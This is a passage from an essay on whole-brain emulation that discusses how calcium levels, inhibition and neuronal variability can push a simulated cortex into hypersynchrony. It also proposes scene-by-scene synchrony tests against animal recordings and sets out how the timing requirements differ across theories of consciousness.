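An emulation with accurate delays could still fall into a slow shared rhythm. In *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015) built the model that Nolte's team later used. They showed that a small change in the concentration of calcium in the fluid around the neurons can be enough to produce such a rhythm.

At a calcium concentration of 2.0 millimoles per litre (mM), which is usual in experiments on brain slices, the simulated neurons fired in shared bursts about once a second. At 1.0 mM, which is close to the concentration in a waking brain, the bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly. Real slices of rat cortex changed in the same way.

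The switch was abrupt and occurred between 1.23 and 1.31 mM in versions of the model based on five different animals. Markram and colleagues cite waking concentrations of 0.9 to 1.1 mM, which rise to 1.2 or 1.3 mM as an animal falls asleep. An emulation set to 1.1 mM could therefore switch to slow, synchronous bursts after an error of less than 0.2 mM.

Calcium has this effect because it makes synapses more likely to release neurotransmitter, and does so to different degrees at excitatory and inhibitory synapses. Lowering the calcium concentration from 2.0 to 1.3 mM shifted the ratio of excitation to inhibition towards inhibition by a factor of about 3.5. Blocking basket cells, which inhibit other neurons at the cell body, moved the network towards synchrony more than blocking other inhibitory neurons did. An emulation therefore needs inhibition of the right strength from the right types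 of neuron. The inhibition must also be fast, because in the synchronous state it seemed to arrive too late to stop activity from spreading.

*Large-scale biophysically detailed model of somatosensory thalamocortical circuits in NetPyNE* reports the same switch in a model that also includes the thalamus. But the model's calcium effects are based on the results of Markram and colleagues, so it is not an independent confirmation.

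An emulation could also fail by being too far from the synchronous state. In the model of Markram and colleagues, neurons tended to fire during imbalances between excitation and inhibition that lasted less than 10 ms. These imbalances controlled the timing of action potentials most precisely near the switch between the synchronous and asynchronous states. Timing was less precise in the synchronous state, and far into the asynchronous state the imbalances were too weak to drive firing effectively. If selective synchrony relies on this mechanism, an emulation would have to stay close to the switch while remaining on the asynchronous side.

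Neuromodulators make the problem harder, because a fall in their levels can switch the same network from waking to sleep, as in Hill and Tononi's model. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most brain models still leave out neuromodulation, and that sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of signals involved. *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems* describes a newer model of 163,528 cells that includes neuromodulators. The wiring alone did not determine that network's state, and its builders still had to adjust the effects of calcium and potassium until it resembled a living brain.

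Differences between neurons also protect a network from sudden synchrony. Rich, Moradi Chameh and colleagues (2022), in *Loss of neuronal heterogeneity in epileptogenic human tissue impairs network resilience*, recorded from excitatory neurons in tissue that surgeons had removed from patients. They measured how far each neuron's voltage had to rise before it fired:

| Tissue | Neurons | Average rise needed | Standard deviation |
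|---|---|---|---|
| From an area that generates seizures | 13 | 21.7 mV | 4.4 mV |
| From an area that does not | 77 | 21.2 mV | 7.8 mV |

The averages were almost the same, but the neurons from seizure-generating tissue varied less. Rich and colleagues built networks with each amount of variation and gradually increased the input to the excitatory neurons. Firing and synchrony rose steadily in the more varied network but jumped suddenly in the more uniform one, as they might at the start of a seizure. This is plausibly because similar neurons reach their thresholds at nearly the same input, whereas varied neurons start firing one by one as the input rises.

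The finding about human tissue is tentative because it rests on 13 neurons from the seizure-generating area and the difference was only modestly significant (p = 0.03). The tissue also came from patients who needed surgery, not from children with absence epilepsy. Still, the finding is a reason to avoid giving every emulated neuron of a type the average properties of that type, which would preserve the averages but remove all the variation. *Distinctive biophysical features of human cell-types* argues that, in disease, a loss of variation can explain abnormal activity in neurons whose average properties look normal.

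However, more variation is not always healthier. *Heterogeneity of voltage gated sodium current density between neurons decorrelates spiking* reports on mice with a mutation that causes a severe childhood epilepsy in people. Their neurons differed in the strength of the sodium currents that produce action potentials, and this variation reduced synchrony. Variation that reduces synchrony can therefore occur in a brain with epilepsy. Too much variation could also stop neurons within a group from firing together, so an emulation has to match the variation in the original brain.

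### How to test an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues argue that predicting a brain's ordinary activity is not a strict enough test, because models with different settings can often reproduce the same recordings. They want tests of behaviour in a real or simulated body, and of responses to controlled disturbances. For selective synchrony, the disturbances should include many different stimuli, because the theory concerns the differences between them.

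A comparison between an animal and its emulation could run as follows:

1. Before mapping the animal's brain, which destroys it, record from neurons in several areas with millisecond precision. Show the animal many scenes, each of them many times.
2. Show the emulation the same scenes.
3. For each scene, measure how strongly each pair of neurons locks together in the beta and gamma rhythms, and with what delay.
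4. Compare the patterns scene by scene. Then compare one half of the animal's own recordings with the other half, to find out how close a match is possible.
5. Repeat the comparison on trials with matching firing rates, so that differences in rate do not look like differences in timing.

The total amount of synchrony cannot serve as a pass mark. Suppose an animal sees a red square with a green circle, then a red circle with a green square. The two scenes involve the same four groups of neurons, which form six pairs. This invented example shows how four systems might respond:

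| System | Groups in step for the first scene | Groups in step for the second scene | Pairs in step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original brain | Red and square; green and circle | Red and circle; green and square | 2 of 6 |
| Emulation stuck in one pattern | Red and square; green and circle | Red and square; green and circle | 2 of 6 |
| Hypersynchronous emulation | All | All | 6 of 6 |
| Emulation with 10 ms of jitter | None | None | 0 of 6 |

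The emulation stuck in one pattern matches the original on the first scene, so its fault shows up only on the second. All four systems could have the same average firing rates.

Researchers would need long recordings to detect small timing errors. If a neuron's vector strength for a 40 Hz rhythm is 0.20, 3 ms of jitter lowers it to 0.15. For this difference to be twice its standard error, the researchers would need about 1,600 action potentials from the brain and as many from the emulation. A neuron that fires five times a second takes more than five minutes to produce 1,600, and they would need that many for every scene. Pooling 100 similar neurons would cut the time to a few seconds but could hide errors in particular neurons.

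Researchers could measure the test's sensitivity by adding known amounts of timing jitter to the animal's recordings. If 5 ms of jitter did not lower the score, a good score for the emulation would not show that its timing was accurate to 5 ms.

Another test would be to increase a stimulus gradually and check for hypersynchrony. When Markram and colleagues set calcium to 2.0 mM, activating just four fibres from the thalamus set off a large, stereotyped response that spread across the whole simulated area. At 1.25 mM, the response grew with the number of fibres and stayed local. A sudden jump in the response of an emulation that is supposed to be awake would suggest that it is in the wrong state. Researchers could also calculate PCI from the emulation's responses to simulated magnetic pulses.

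The emulation should still produce slow waves when its neuromodulators fall to sleep levels. If it doesn't, it may have avoided hypersynchrony only because its neurons interact too weakly.

Current recording methods could capture only part of this timing. Calcium imaging can follow about a million neurons in a mouse, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues it often captures only 1 to 30 images a second. Even at 30, the gap between images is longer than one cycle of a 40 Hz rhythm. Electrodes can time action potentials to the millisecond, but they usually reach only hundreds or a few thousand neurons. Voltage imaging may eventually combine speed with coverage, and has approached tens of thousands of neurons in young zebrafish. In people, researchers can record single neurons only in small parts of the brain and during medical treatment, so they could not check most of a human emulation's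 timing against the original brain.

### How the demand depends on the theory

The strict limits on jitter apply only if consciousness requires selective synchrony in the gamma rhythm. If synchrony in the beta rhythm is enough, the limits are looser. At 20 Hz, two neurons would keep 90% of their locking with jitter of 2.6 ms, twice the jitter allowed at 40 Hz.

If synchrony matters only as a means to differentiation and integration, its role doesn't imply a fixed timing requirement in milliseconds. A faithful copy of a human brain might still need precise timing, but an engineer could in principle produce the same differentiation in some other way.

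Firing rates tolerate much larger timing errors than synchrony does. Roelfsema argues that the brain binds features by raising firing rates, which a receiving area could detect over about 50 ms. If a neuron fires at a steady rate, jitter of 10 ms moves about 8% of its action potentials out of any 100 ms window and, on average, the same number in, so its average count stays the same. This is a theory of binding, though, and applying it to consciousness would take a further argument.

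Even a theorist who thinks only firing rates matter cannot ignore timing completely, because a neuron that fires when its inputs arrive together may not fire when they are spread out. Jitter could therefore lower firing rates unless the programmer compensated, for example by strengthening the synapses.

Under integrated information theory, by contrast, even perfect timing in the software would not produce experience if the computer's circuits did not integrate information in the right way. Φ depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, and in an emulation those parts are the computer's circuits, not the simulated neurons. Tononi does not require biological material, so a machine with a separate physical circuit for each neuron, connected as in the brain, might be conscious. In such a machine, the timing of electrical signals could matter.

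A synchrony theorist also has to decide whether synchrony must be physical. A processor can calculate two simultaneous action potentials one after the other and give both the same simulated time. That is enough if experience depends on the relations within the model. If it depends on events that physically coincide, the emulation may lack synchrony even when every simulated time is correct. The theorists discussed here were writing about brains, where the two kinds of timing are the same.

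| What consciousness requires | What the emulation needs | The most relevant test |
|---|---|---|
| Selective gamma synchrony | Jitter of about 1 ms and delay errors well below 3 ms, for a 40 Hz rhythm | Which neurons lock together for each scene, and with what delay |
| Selective beta synchrony | About twice as much jitter allowed, for a 20 Hz rhythm | The same test in the beta rhythm |
| Differentiation and integration, however achieved | Timing good enough to keep responses varied and widespread | Responses to simulated pulses |
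| The right firing rates | Correct rates over about 50 to 100 ms | Firing rates for each scene |
| Integrated information in the hardware | Circuits with the right causal structure | Analysis of the computer itself |

An emulation would also let researchers run the jitter experiment proposed for monkeys. They could jitter the spike times in one area without changing its firing rates and ask the emulation what it saw. If it stopped reporting objects, precise timing would have a function in perception. If its reports stayed the same, a synchrony theorist could still say that the experience had disappeared, but she would then have to explain why anyone should trust the reports the emulation gave before the jitter.
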